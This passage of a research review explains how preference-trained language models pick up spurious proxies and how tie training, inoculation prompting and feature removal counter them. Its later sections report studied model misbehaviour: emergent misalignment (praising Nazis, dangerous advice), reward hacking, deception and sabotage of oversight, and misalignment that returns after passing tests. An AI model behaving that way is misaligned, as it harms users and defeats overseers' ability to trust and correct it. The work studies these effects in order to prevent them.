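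The two terms have opposite signs when all three quantities are positive. A proxy correlated with quality gets some of its power to predict the winner from that correlation, and μs includes this part. The second term subtracts it, as a regression does when it fits two correlated variants together, which leaves the proxy's power to predict the winner beyond what quality explains.

For example, let ρ be 0.8 and μc be 0.2. If length predicts the winner only through its correlation with quality, μs is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and length gets no weight. If μs is 0.18, length gets 36% as much weight as quality. If μs is zero, length gets a negative weight, 80% as large as the weight on quality.

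The proxy's weight does harm only if the proxy's relation to answer quality changes after training. Moya and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, the loss of performance is proportional to the proxy's weight times the change in its average difference between better and worse answers. A model that favours long answers will do well while the better answers are longer, much as a polygenic score works in the population it came from.

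### Why more data may not help

The weight in the formula depends on μs, μc and ρ, which are properties of the data source, and not on the number of pairs, so more pairs from that source only make the estimate of the weight more precise. Moya and colleagues divide the shortfall after deployment into an estimation error, which shrinks as the data grow, and an error due to the change in conditions, which does not.

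In a correctly specified linear regression, by contrast, the proxy's weight would fall to zero with unlimited data. A marker's covariance with a trait is r times that of its causal variant, so the two terms of the numerator cancel. Moya and colleagues prove that the weight is "generically" non-zero, meaning that it is zero only if the averages and correlations cancel exactly. But they do cancel for a proxy that behaves like a genetic marker. If judges choose on quality alone and the differences between answers follow a joint normal distribution, μs equals ρμc. The full DPO loss gives a weight of zero even without the normal distribution, if a logistic model of the causal features correctly describes the judges' choices.

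The result therefore matters most for proxies that are unlike markers. Judges may reward length itself, or length may carry information about quality that the model's other features lack. Quality may also depend on the features in a more complicated way than a weighted sum, and a proxy can then make up for part of the resulting error.

One of Moya and colleagues' experiments is an example of missing information. They trained a neural network on simulated pairs and tested it on pairs in which the proxies' relation to quality was reversed. Its accuracy stayed near 25%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, even as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. The network's inputs don't include quality itself. Each of the ten causal features measures quality with a noise level of 1, while one of the proxies has a coefficient of 6 on quality and a noise level of only 0.15. That proxy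 predicts the winner better than all the causal features together, so relying on it improves the network's predictions on the training data. Colour in Coloured MNIST was likewise a better guide to the training labels than the digit's shape.

A marker-like proxy can still keep some weight if training stops early. At the first step, each feature's weight changes in proportion to its average difference, so the proxy gains weight from its correlation with the cause before training corrects for it. In the two-feature model, gradient descent learns the sum of the two weights at a rate proportional to 1 + ρ and their difference at a rate proportional to 1 − ρ. When ρ is 0.99, the difference takes 199 times as long to learn as the sum, so quality and length have nearly equal weights for most of that time. When ρ is 0.8, it takes only 9 times as long.

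Another simulation fits this description. The features were normally distributed, the proxies were correlated with the causal features, and the simulated judges used only the causal ones. The proxies' weights rose above the predicted value and then drifted down, but they were still above it after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute the mismatch to margins that had grown too large for the straight-line approximation.

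### Correcting for a known proxy

If developers know the proxy, they can change the loss to correct for it. Curci and colleagues used a version of DPO that divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens (words or parts of words), so that an answer does not gain from length alone. Other methods penalise length directly or train the reward model to score length separately from quality. But correcting for length leaves the other proxies in place. Models trained on Curci and colleagues' single-pair data did badly even with the corrected loss, including those trained on the OLMo 2 pairs in which winners were not usually longer.

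Another approach is to balance the data so that winners and losers have the same average amount of the proxy. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) does this with writing style in a method for teaching models new facts, and acknowledges that balancing the averages does not remove leakage through correlation. In the formula, balancing sets μs to zero, but if accurate answers still tend to have a certain style, ρ stays positive and the model eventually learns to avoid that style. The method guards against this by limiting training, which makes sense because the first step changes the proxy's weight in proportion to μs alone, and leakage builds up only as the causal weight grows.

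*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* proposes PRISM, a more general correction that aims to treat length, tone and sycophancy together by learning a reward that is invariant to such features.

### Tied pairs

Moya and colleagues' remedy is *tie training*. It adds training pairs whose answers are equally good but differ in their proxies, and picks the "winner" of each pair at random. The ties are treated as ordinary pairs, with the same loss.

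Random labels on tied pairs reduce the weight on proxies because the loss is convex (it curves upwards). Suppose the model scores the longer answer in a tied pair higher by a margin of 2. If the longer answer is labelled better, the loss pushes the margin up with a force of 1 − σ(2) = 0.12. If the shorter answer is labelled better, the loss pushes the margin down with a force of 0.88. The two labels are equally likely, so the average push is 0.38 downwards. The pushes balance only at a margin of zero, where both answers get the same score. Quality is the same in both answers and cancels out of the margin, so the only way to reduce the margin is to reduce the weight on the proxy.

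In the two-feature model, let t be the share of ties in the training set and v the average squared difference in length within them. The weight on length becomes

weight on length = (2/β) × (μs − ρμc)/(1 − ρ² + k), where k = tv/(1 − t)

The numerator is unchanged and the denominator is larger. The table gives the weight on length as a percentage of the weight on quality, again with ρ = 0.8 and μc = 0.2.

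| Average difference in length, μs | No ties | 30% ties, v = 1 | 30% ties, v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100% | 32% | 10% |
| 0.18 | 36% | 14% | 5% |
| 0.16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | −80% | −56% | −29% |

Ties shrink the weight on length towards zero whether it is positive or negative, so unlike balancing the averages, they can't make the model penalize long answers. They shrink it more when the tied answers differ more in length. With several proxies, the proof needs a further condition to rule out sets of ties in which reducing one proxy's weight increases the model's reliance on another.

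Tied pairs act like a penalty on the proxies' weights alone, so they avoid the sharing of weight that Bombari and Mondelli found with ordinary penalties.

A tie is also a distinguishing example, because its two answers differ in length but not in quality. When ρ is 0.99, r² between the differences in quality and length is 0.98. Making 30% of the pairs ties with v = 1 lowers it to 0.69. In this example ties remove 96% of the proxy's weight, compared with 54% when ρ is 0.8, so they help most when the correlation is strong.

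In the neural network experiment, making a quarter of the pairs ties raised accuracy under reversed proxies from about 25% to about 70%. The benefit was small with few training pairs and grew as more were added. Moya and colleagues' division of the error predicts this pattern, since estimation error dominates in small samples and ties do little to reduce it.

### The hotel experiment

Moya and colleagues also tested ties on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The model reads a description of a traveller and two hotels, and recommends one of the hotels. Which hotel is better depends on price, distance, star rating and the amenities the traveller needs. Seven other details, such as the street number, the age of the building and the size of the lobby, don't affect which is better, but in the training data they had a correlation of 0.99 with a hotel's true value.

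The researchers trained the model with DPO on 5,000 ordinary pairs, with and without added ties. The two hotels in a tie had nearly equal value. In an *informative* tie, one hotel, chosen at random, got the best settings of all seven details and the other got the worst. In an *uninformative* tie, the details followed the hotels' values as usual, so they differed little. The table shows the share of correct recommendations when the test data kept the correlation, removed it or reversed it.

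| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Training with ties did not lower the score when the correlation held, and raised it by 23 points when the correlation reversed. The models trained with ties also had more training data in total, but this can't explain why informative ties worked better than the same number of uninformative ones. In a separate test that varied the share of ties, the first 10% produced about half of the total gain.

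Even with informative ties, the model did worse on the tests where the correlation was removed or reversed, so it still used the irrelevant details. Removing the correlation lowered its performance more than reversing the correlation did, perhaps because two hotels of similar value have similar details when the correlation is reversed but can have very different ones when the details are random.

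The experiment doesn't show why the model relied on the details. The model made a single pass through 5,000 pairs in which the details almost always agreed with the hotels' value, so it may not have had enough training to separate the two. The theory suggests that ties would help in that case too. With ρ at 0.99, the slowest part of learning takes 199 times as long as the fastest, and adding 30% ties with v = 1 reduces that ratio to 11.

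### Which ties to use

Ties take effort to make, and some reduce the model's reliance on proxies much more than others. If the model already has no preference between two tied answers, training on them changes nothing. Moya, Matlia and colleagues derived a formula for the size of this reduction after a small amount of training on one tie. In simulations with the simplified model, the formula correctly predicted whether a tie would help or harm in 99.8% of cases.

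The formula requires knowing the proxies and how the loss curves around the current weights, and calculating that curvature takes a lot of computation for a large network. The researchers therefore also propose a rule that needs less computation: train the model on ordinary pairs first, measure its margin m on each tie, and keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction. If the differences within ties follow a suitable normal distribution, a tie's expected benefit is proportional to m × tanh(m/2). A tie with a margin of 2 has about 12 times the expected benefit of one with a margin of 0.5.

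They tested the rule with the same Llama model on a version of the hotel task and on a task in which the model had to prefer the safer of two answers. In the second task, the safer answer usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test. The table gives accuracy with the correlation reversed, after training with 500 ties.

| Task | Ties chosen at random | Ties with the largest margins |
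|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On the hotel task, 300 tied pairs chosen by margin did better than 750 chosen at random. The rule, which takes less compute than the formula, did about as well on the hotel task and better on the emoji task.

Like the minimax-regret method for game-playing agents, this method uses the model's own behaviour to find the examples that would correct it, so selecting them doesn't require a list of proxies. Both methods still need a supply of suitable examples, and here the researchers had made the tied pairs by altering proxies they already knew.

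### When the judge is biased

Outside a simulation, somebody has to judge whether two answers are equally good, and the proxies may bias that judgement too. A judge who likes long answers may rate a good short answer and a worse long one as tied.

Suppose a judge's impression of an answer is its quality plus b times its length. If two answers look equal to this judge, the longer one is worse by b for every extra unit of length. Random labels push the model towards having no preference between them, which requires a weight on length equal to b times the weight on quality. Training on tied pairs therefore moves the model towards the judge's bias instead of towards giving length no weight.

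Moya and colleagues accept that developers can rarely verify that two answers are equally good. They argue that the method works as long as tied answers differ much less in quality than in their proxies. They tested this in the simplified model with tied answers that differed slightly in quality, and the proxies' weights still fell sharply. But these differences in quality were independent of the proxies. The simulation doesn't cover a judge with a bias towards length, whose errors depend on length.

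Tie training can still help if the people who check the ties are more careful than those who labelled the ordinary pairs. If the ordinary labels reflect a bias of 0.5 and the ties a bias of 0.1, training on the ties will move the model's bias from 0.5 towards 0.1. Ties can't remove a bias that the most careful available judge shares. This may be a serious limit for flattery, since a judge who holds a mistaken belief may not notice that an answer is wrong to agree with it. Neither of the two papers on ties tests them on flattery.

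Random labels do keep judges' bias towards length from affecting which of two nearly equal answers wins, because the longer answer wins half the time whatever the judge prefers. If developers instead asked judges which answer was slightly better and trained on their choices, even a slight bias towards length would often decide the choice, so longer answers would win more often and μs would rise.

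Developers may also be able to make ties without comparing finished answers. If they know the proxy, they can change it directly, for example by removing the emojis from an answer and keeping the words. This is an intervention like the single-letter edit at *FTO*, and it produces a tie as long as it doesn't affect quality. If they only suspect certain proxies, they can rewrite answers to be longer or more formal with the same content. Moya and colleagues also suggest pairing answers to different prompts, which would vary many features at once without anyone naming them. They leave open how to do any of this reliably at scale.

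Choosing ties by margin could make a biased judge's mistakes more harmful. A large margin may mean the model is relying on a proxy, but it may also mean one answer is better and the judge wrongly called a tie. The rule would select both kinds of pair, and training on the second kind would teach the model to ignore a real difference in quality. This could hardly happen in the experiments, because the researchers built the tied answers to be equal or nearly equal in quality.

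## Traits that occur together in every fine-tuning example

In the hotel experiment, the irrelevant details had a correlation of 0.99 with a hotel's value, so a few examples still distinguished the two. Some datasets have no such examples. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) made one from school mathematics problems in *Inoculation Prompting*. They rewrote every answer in Spanish and in all capital letters, keeping it correct, then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the results (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset). When they tested the model on general requests instead of mathematics, it answered in Spanish and in capitals.

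Suppose a developer wants the capitals but not the Spanish. Every example in the dataset has both traits, so neither varies and the formula for r² gives zero divided by zero. If we add the model's answers from before fine-tuning, which have neither trait, the two traits always occur together and r² is 1. More answers of the same kind would not help separate them.

In fine-mapping, there is a fact about which variant causes the disease even when two variants are in perfect LD. The mathematics problems differ because nothing in them makes capitals right and Spanish wrong, so the developer has to say which trait is unwanted.

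### Inoculation prompting

The developer could supply distinguishing examples by translating the answers into English or by adding new answers that are in capitals but not in Spanish. Tan and colleagues instead leave the answers as they are and add an instruction to every training example, such as "You always speak in Spanish". When they remove the instruction after training, the model expresses mainly the other trait. They call this *inoculation prompting*.

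The method worked on GPT-4.1 for either trait. After training with the Spanish instruction, the model almost never answered in Spanish but often used capitals. After training with an instruction to capitalise, it used almost no capitals but still answered in Spanish. The separation was imperfect, because the model trained with the Spanish instruction also capitalised less than it did after ordinary fine-tuning, which Tan and colleagues could not explain.

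They repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model with public weights, and tested it with two instructions that mentioned neither trait. The table shows the share of answers that had exactly one of the traits.

| Training | Test instruction | Capitals only | Spanish only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | "You are a helpful assistant." | 1% | 3% |
| No inoculation | The same, plus "Be concise." | 2% | 0% |
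| Inoculated against Spanish | "You are a helpful assistant." | 35% | 4% |
| Inoculated against Spanish | The same, plus "Be concise." | 75% | 0% |
| Inoculated against capitals | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0% | 100% |
| Inoculated against capitals | The same, plus "Be concise." | 0% | 96% |

Inoculating against capitals separated the traits almost perfectly. Inoculating against Spanish worked less well, and the result depended on the test instruction. Tan and colleagues write that Qwen's capitalisation was not impaired, but they base this on the tests with "Be concise". In the other test, 61% of answers had both traits or neither, so capitalisation may have been impaired there.

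### What breaks the tie

Training raises the probability of the answers in the dataset, and it changes the model more when an answer is unlikely. Suppose that before fine-tuning the model has a 1% chance of answering in Spanish and, independently, a 1% chance of using capitals. With the standard loss, the push towards each trait is one minus its probability, or 0.99 for both. An instruction to speak Spanish might raise the probability of Spanish to 98%. The push towards Spanish is then only 0.02, about a fiftieth of the push towards capitals.

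According to Tan and colleagues, the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. Measurements taken during Qwen's training fit this explanation. With the Spanish instruction, the probability of a capitalised English answer to a neutral prompt quickly rose to nearly 1, while the probability of a Spanish answer in ordinary letters soon stopped rising.

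*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) calls this "explaining away" and measures how much an instruction explains:

A = log π₀(y | x, instruction) − log π₀(y | x, neutral prompt)

Here π₀ is the probability the model gives to answer y to request x before training. In the example, a Spanish answer in capitals has a surprise (minus the natural logarithm of its probability) of 9.2 with a neutral prompt. The instruction has an A of 4.6, which leaves 4.6 for training to account for, almost all of it due to the capitals. SuSiE similarly subtracts its current estimates of the other effects before fitting the next one.

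The answers are the same with and without inoculation, so they can't separate the traits. The instruction identifies the unwanted trait, and the model learned what the instruction means from earlier training text, which includes Spanish in ordinary letters and English in capitals. The examples that distinguish the traits are therefore in the earlier data, just as networks learned to tell birds from backgrounds on ImageNet before they were trained on Waterbirds.

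A prior has the same role in fine-mapping when two variants are in perfect LD. If exactly one of them is causal and a geneticist considers the first nine times as likely as the second, their PIPs are 0.9 and 0.1 however many people the study includes. The study therefore can't correct the prior if it is wrong.

Tan and colleagues tested the role of prior knowledge directly. They first taught Qwen to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on German answers only:

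- With "You are a helpful assistant" as the training instruction, the model began to speak German even as Bob.
- With "You are Alice", it continued to speak Spanish as Bob, so the German had not spread.
- With "You are Alice" but without the first stage of training, the German spread to Bob again.

The last two models were trained on identical data in the second stage and differed only in what they had learned earlier. In a related test, a model that had learned that Bob speaks Spanish and Alice uses capitals was trained on capitalised Spanish answers. "You are Bob" inoculated against Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" was much weaker against capitals, so a learned association doesn't guarantee that the prompt will work.

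The meaning of an instruction doesn't always determine its effect. In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a preference from data that seem unrelated to it. Tan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to love owls, had it write lists of random numbers and fine-tuned another copy on the lists. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%. Telling the copy during fine-tuning to love owls prevented the increase, as did telling it to hate them, but telling it to love birds did not. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to favour the word "owl" itself.

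Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently discovered inoculation prompting and proposed choosing the instruction that most strongly brings out the unwanted trait before training, because such instructions tend to suppress the trait better afterwards. Developers can therefore compare many instructions without a training run for each.

### A second tie

The instruction also appears in every training example, alongside both traits, so the rules "use capitals" and "use capitals when told to speak Spanish" fit the data equally well. If the model learns the second rule, it stops using capitals when the developer removes the instruction. This may be why GPT-4.1 capitalised less.

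Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this effect conditionalisation. When they reran the Spanish and capitals experiment, a fixed inoculation instruction suppressed both traits. Rephrasing the instruction in many ways during training weakened its association with the wanted trait. That trait partly returned, but the unwanted trait increased too.

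Training with irrelevant sentences, such as facts about honey or Venus, also suppressed some traits in several other experiments, occasionally as much as real inoculation did. Part of the benefit in those cases must come from the change of prompt between training and testing, regardless of the instruction's meaning. In the Spanish and capitals experiment, however, irrelevant sentences suppressed neither trait. Each condition had only one training run, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

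Riché and Warncke still conclude that genuine inoculation is the main effect when the method works well. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* supports this, reporting that instructions describing an unwanted trait reduced misalignment more than placebo instructions did. In three models of 6.9 billion parameters, the strongest trait-describing instructions lowered the misalignment rate from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

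### Emergent misalignment

The misalignment in that study was *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

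In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. They also produced it with reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer. They suggest that this simple signal is enough because the model already has a representation of malicious behaviour. Tan and colleagues produced the effect with harmless answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

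As with the Spanish answers, the coding examples fit two explanations equally well. A malicious assistant would write insecure code, and so would an assistant with one bad programming habit. Ordinary fine-tuning on these examples often produces the broader, malicious behaviour.

Inoculation favours the narrow explanation. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and removed it for testing. Emergent misalignment almost disappeared in models trained on insecure code, cheating on tests or unpopular tastes, but the models kept the narrow behaviour. In the insecure-code experiment, an instruction that mentioned errors in the code also worked, while a similarly worded placebo that didn't mention them gave no protection.

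### Linkage or pleiotropy

Geneticists face a similar question when two traits tend to occur in the same people. The cause may be *linkage* between two variants that each affect one trait, or *pleiotropy*, in which one variant affects both traits. Geneticists can use recombination to distinguish the two, because it eventually separates linked variants and their traits but can't separate two effects of one variant.

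If emergent misalignment is like linkage, a model has separate mechanisms for different kinds of bad behaviour, and training strengthens them together because the behaviours were associated in earlier text. If it is like pleiotropy, a single internal cause produces all of these behaviours.

Much of the evidence for pleiotropy comes from studying models' internal activity. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, then strengthened or weakened them one at a time. Of 2.1 million features, they identified the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. One of these, called the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it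 suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

This feature may come from fiction and other writing about bad characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. A search of a million web documents for text associated with these features repeatedly returned stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

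Earlier work found that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice shift in similar internal directions. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether the same parts of the network are responsible. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads, the components that carry information between words, by how far each one moved the original model towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings were random, a thousand such comparisons would produce fewer than one shared head on average. However, the copies started from the same weights, which makes some overlap likely.

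They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the original model's heads.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

This is an intervention, so it is stronger evidence than the overlap alone. But the test used only nine prompts, and a good deal of misalignment remained, especially in the medical copy.

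Strengthening a feature or replacing a head also may not isolate a single cause. Swapping a whole haplotype would change two traits together even if each trait had its own causal variant. Haseeb and Tahir's direction is an average difference between aligned and misaligned answers, which they note may include differences in content or style.

Behavioural tests support both readings. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets each and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. One component accounted for 77.5% of the variation, and all eight behaviours rose with it. The behaviours varied along the equivalent of about 1.6 independent dimensions, compared with about 7.4 when the researchers shuffled the data.

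This looks like pleiotropy, but it could also reflect how much each model learned from fine-tuning. Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average before the analysis, which left mostly differences between models. Some models changed much more than others after the same training, and one barely changed, perhaps because the fine-tuning method didn't reach much of its unusual architecture. A model that learns little from fine-tuning will score low on all eight behaviours even if each has a separate cause. Geneticists have the same problem when they pool populations that differ in many traits at once.

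The remaining variation supports linkage. A second component (9.8% of the total) consisted mainly of deception, and a third (4.1%) mainly of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the usual eight-question test of misalignment, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase. Wang and colleagues also found that training a model to cheat on real programming tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight without causing broad misalignment.

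The inoculation results also count against a strict version of pleiotropy. If insecure code and general malice could only come from the same internal cause, no instruction could have kept the first while removing the second. More plausibly, insecure code can come from either a narrow habit or a broad, pleiotropic cause, and ordinary training tends to strengthen the broad one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to get a narrower solution by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong case of a model that fitted the training data as well and behaved better elsewhere. They also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicted how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards, which again suggests that prior knowledge matters.

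Pleiotropy therefore seems to explain most of emergent misalignment, though deception seems partly separate. The evidence is weaker than it would be for a gene, because nobody has shown that the persona features are single causes. Surface features of the data can also mislead researchers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately. Once the researchers had made the lengths comparable, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

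### When inoculation fails

Inoculation may hide an unwanted trait instead of removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that models that pass the standard tests after inoculation can become misaligned again when a prompt resembles their training context. They found the same in models treated with harmless data. *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting* (2026) reports that an extra stage of training for consistent behaviour across prompts reduces the problem and takes little compute.

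Suppressing a trait also isn't enough when the model needs to do something else instead. A model that stops agreeing with a user's false claim should give the right answer, but inoculation doesn't teach it the right answer. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested this with questions about greatest common divisors and found that the method rarely produced genuine corrections.

Results in reinforcement learning are mixed. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work in which the method gave only partial protection against reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. The method did better against the misalignment that reward hacking can cause. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, cite a 75–90% reduction in this misalignment in Anthropic's training. They also point out a risk specific to reinforcement learning.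 Because the model produces its own training examples, an instruction to misbehave can make it try more bad strategies.

### Inoculation without an instruction

An instruction can't make a model do something it is unable or unwilling to do, so some traits have no effective inoculation prompt. Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with an *inoculation adapter*, a small set of extra weights:

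1. Train the adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait. These can come from an unrelated dataset.
2. Attach it to the model and freeze it. Train a second adapter on the data that contain both traits.
3. Discard the first adapter and keep the second.

The first adapter already produces the unwanted trait, so the second has less reason to learn it.

In the hardest test, the training answers were French text enciphered by shifting each letter by an amount that depended on its position in the word. The goal was to train a model to answer in French without learning the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed because the original model could not write in the cipher when instructed to. With the adapters, the models learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although the fine-tuning data contained no ordinary French words.

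Separating the traits with adapters takes new data as well as prior knowledge. The examples in step 1 provide that data because they show one trait without the other, even though they come from a different source. An engineer who can't find examples of the wanted trait alone may still be able to find examples of the unwanted trait alone.

Across nine experiments, the basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting. Two variants, which learn when to reduce the first adapter's influence, kept more of the wanted traits but suppressed the unwanted ones less. On average, the three versions offered better trade-offs than inoculation prompting and three other methods, one of which removes the unwanted concept from the network's activations. The confidence intervals were too wide to show how much better the three versions were.

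### A few clean examples

*Stratified inoculation* addresses the second tie, between the instruction and the wanted trait. It assumes that a developer can find a few clean examples, which have only the wanted trait. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) add the inoculation instruction only to the other examples. They give the clean ones varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait. In the training data, the wanted trait therefore appears both with and without the instruction, while the unwanted trait appears only with it.

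In the main experiments, 5% of the examples were clean, and the researchers repeated these until they made up 25% of training. They tested six pairs of traits, including French with capitals and technical vocabulary with harmful financial advice. The stratified method left less of the unwanted trait than ordinary inoculation did in every experiment, and on average it kept more of the wanted one. It also reduced emergent misalignment in all three experiments with harmful advice.

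The clean examples alone don't account for the improvement. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated the same examples equally often but gave all of them the inoculation instruction, the results were worse on both measures. Some clean examples must appear without the instruction to show that the wanted trait doesn't depend on it. Clean examples must also contain the wanted trait. In the experiment with French and capitals, replacing them with answers that had neither trait kept the capitals rare, but the model produced little more French than before fine-tuning.

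When the 5% clean set was repeated to fill a quarter of training, about as much of the unwanted trait got through as when 25% or 50% of the examples were clean and all different. Even repeating a 1% set helped. A developer who has to find clean examples in mixed data is safer selecting too few than too many, because mistaking mixed examples for clean ones let much more of the unwanted trait through, while mistakenly giving clean examples the inoculation instruction made little difference.

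## Which feature does a trained model use? Occupation and gender in biographies

Most of the methods so far try to control what a model learns. Someone who already has a trained model may instead want to know which feature drives its output. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) studied this with professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. The task was to tell professors from nurses. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so occupation and gender matched perfectly (r² = 1).

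The researchers trained classifiers on the internal activity of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and tested them on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The Pythia classifier identified the occupation in 62% of these biographies, but its answers matched the person's gender in 87% (counting "nurse" as female). These figures imply that for male nurses and female professors, the classifier gave the answer that matched gender about 75% of the time. The Gemma classifier did so about 64% of the time.

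This test shows what the classifiers relied on, but it requires labelled biographies of male nurses and female professors. Marks and colleagues wanted a method for developers who have no such biographies.

### Sparse autoencoders and attribution

At each layer, a language model represents text as a list of numbers called activations. A single number usually responds to several unrelated things, so reading them one at a time explains little. A *sparse autoencoder*, the kind of network that researchers used to find the "toxic persona" feature, rewrites the activations x as a sum of learned directions:

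x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_m v_m + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction, and each f is zero or a positive number that measures how strongly that direction is present. The vector b is the same for every input, and ε is the reconstruction error. Training keeps ε small while penalising large values of f, so only a few directions are active for any one text. Marks and colleagues' autoencoders for Pythia had 64 times as many directions as each activation vector had entries.

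Researchers treat each direction as a feature and, because the features aren't named in advance, infer its meaning from the texts that activate it most. The autoencoder provides a list of candidate features, like the variants in a stretch of the genome.

To measure how much a feature matters to the classifier, a researcher can set its f to zero, run the model again and see how much the loss changes. Doing this separately for every feature is slow, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effect from the slope of the loss:

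change in loss ≈ (slope of the loss with respect to f) × (0 − f)

If f is 3 and the slope is −0.2, removing the feature raises the loss by about 0.6. One backward pass gives the slopes for all the features. The estimate is poor where the loss curves sharply, so the researchers averaged the slope over ten points between zero and the feature's actual value.

### Removing the gender features

Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

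1. Use attribution to list the features that most affect the classifier on its own training data. This gave 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.
2. Have a person inspect each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 and 43 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
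4. If necessary, retrain the final layer on the original training set.

The table gives accuracies on the balanced set. A classifier that ignores gender should match it 50% of the time.

| Method | Pythia: occupation | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: occupation | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
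| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Ideal: trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

With retraining, SHIFT performed nearly as well as the ideal classifier on both models. Concept bottleneck probing, the main alternative that also needs no balanced labels, classifies a biography only by how similar the model's activations on it are to a set of concept vectors.

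The retraining in step 4 used the same biographies of male professors and female nurses, yet it raised Gemma's accuracy from 76% to 95% without bringing back the reliance on gender. Most of the gender information was gone, so the new layer had to use the information that remained. Retraining the last layer of an image classifier, by contrast, required a balanced set of photographs.

The researchers also tried removing individual neurons (single numbers in the activations) instead of autoencoder features. They found the neurons too hard to interpret, so they used the balanced labels to choose which to remove. Even with this advantage, Pythia's worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5%, because the neurons most involved in predicting gender also helped predict occupation.

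Since r² was 1, the labels could not have separated gender from occupation. A person judged that gender was irrelevant, and the autoencoders had learned their features from large collections of general text, where gender and occupation vary separately. Inoculation prompting also relies on a person's judgement and on earlier training.

Judging a feature's relevance was easier here because the researchers had built the dataset and knew which proxy to expect. It would be harder with features like the ink marks on skin lesions, which carry real information about the diagnosis. Marks and colleagues also acknowledge that different people may label the same feature differently.

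In a 2025 method called *concept ablation fine-tuning*, a researcher finds the directions that represent an unwanted concept and deletes them from the activations throughout fine-tuning, so the model can't use that concept to fit the data. Riché and colleagues included a method of this kind in their comparison with inoculation adapters.

### Why the classifiers chose gender

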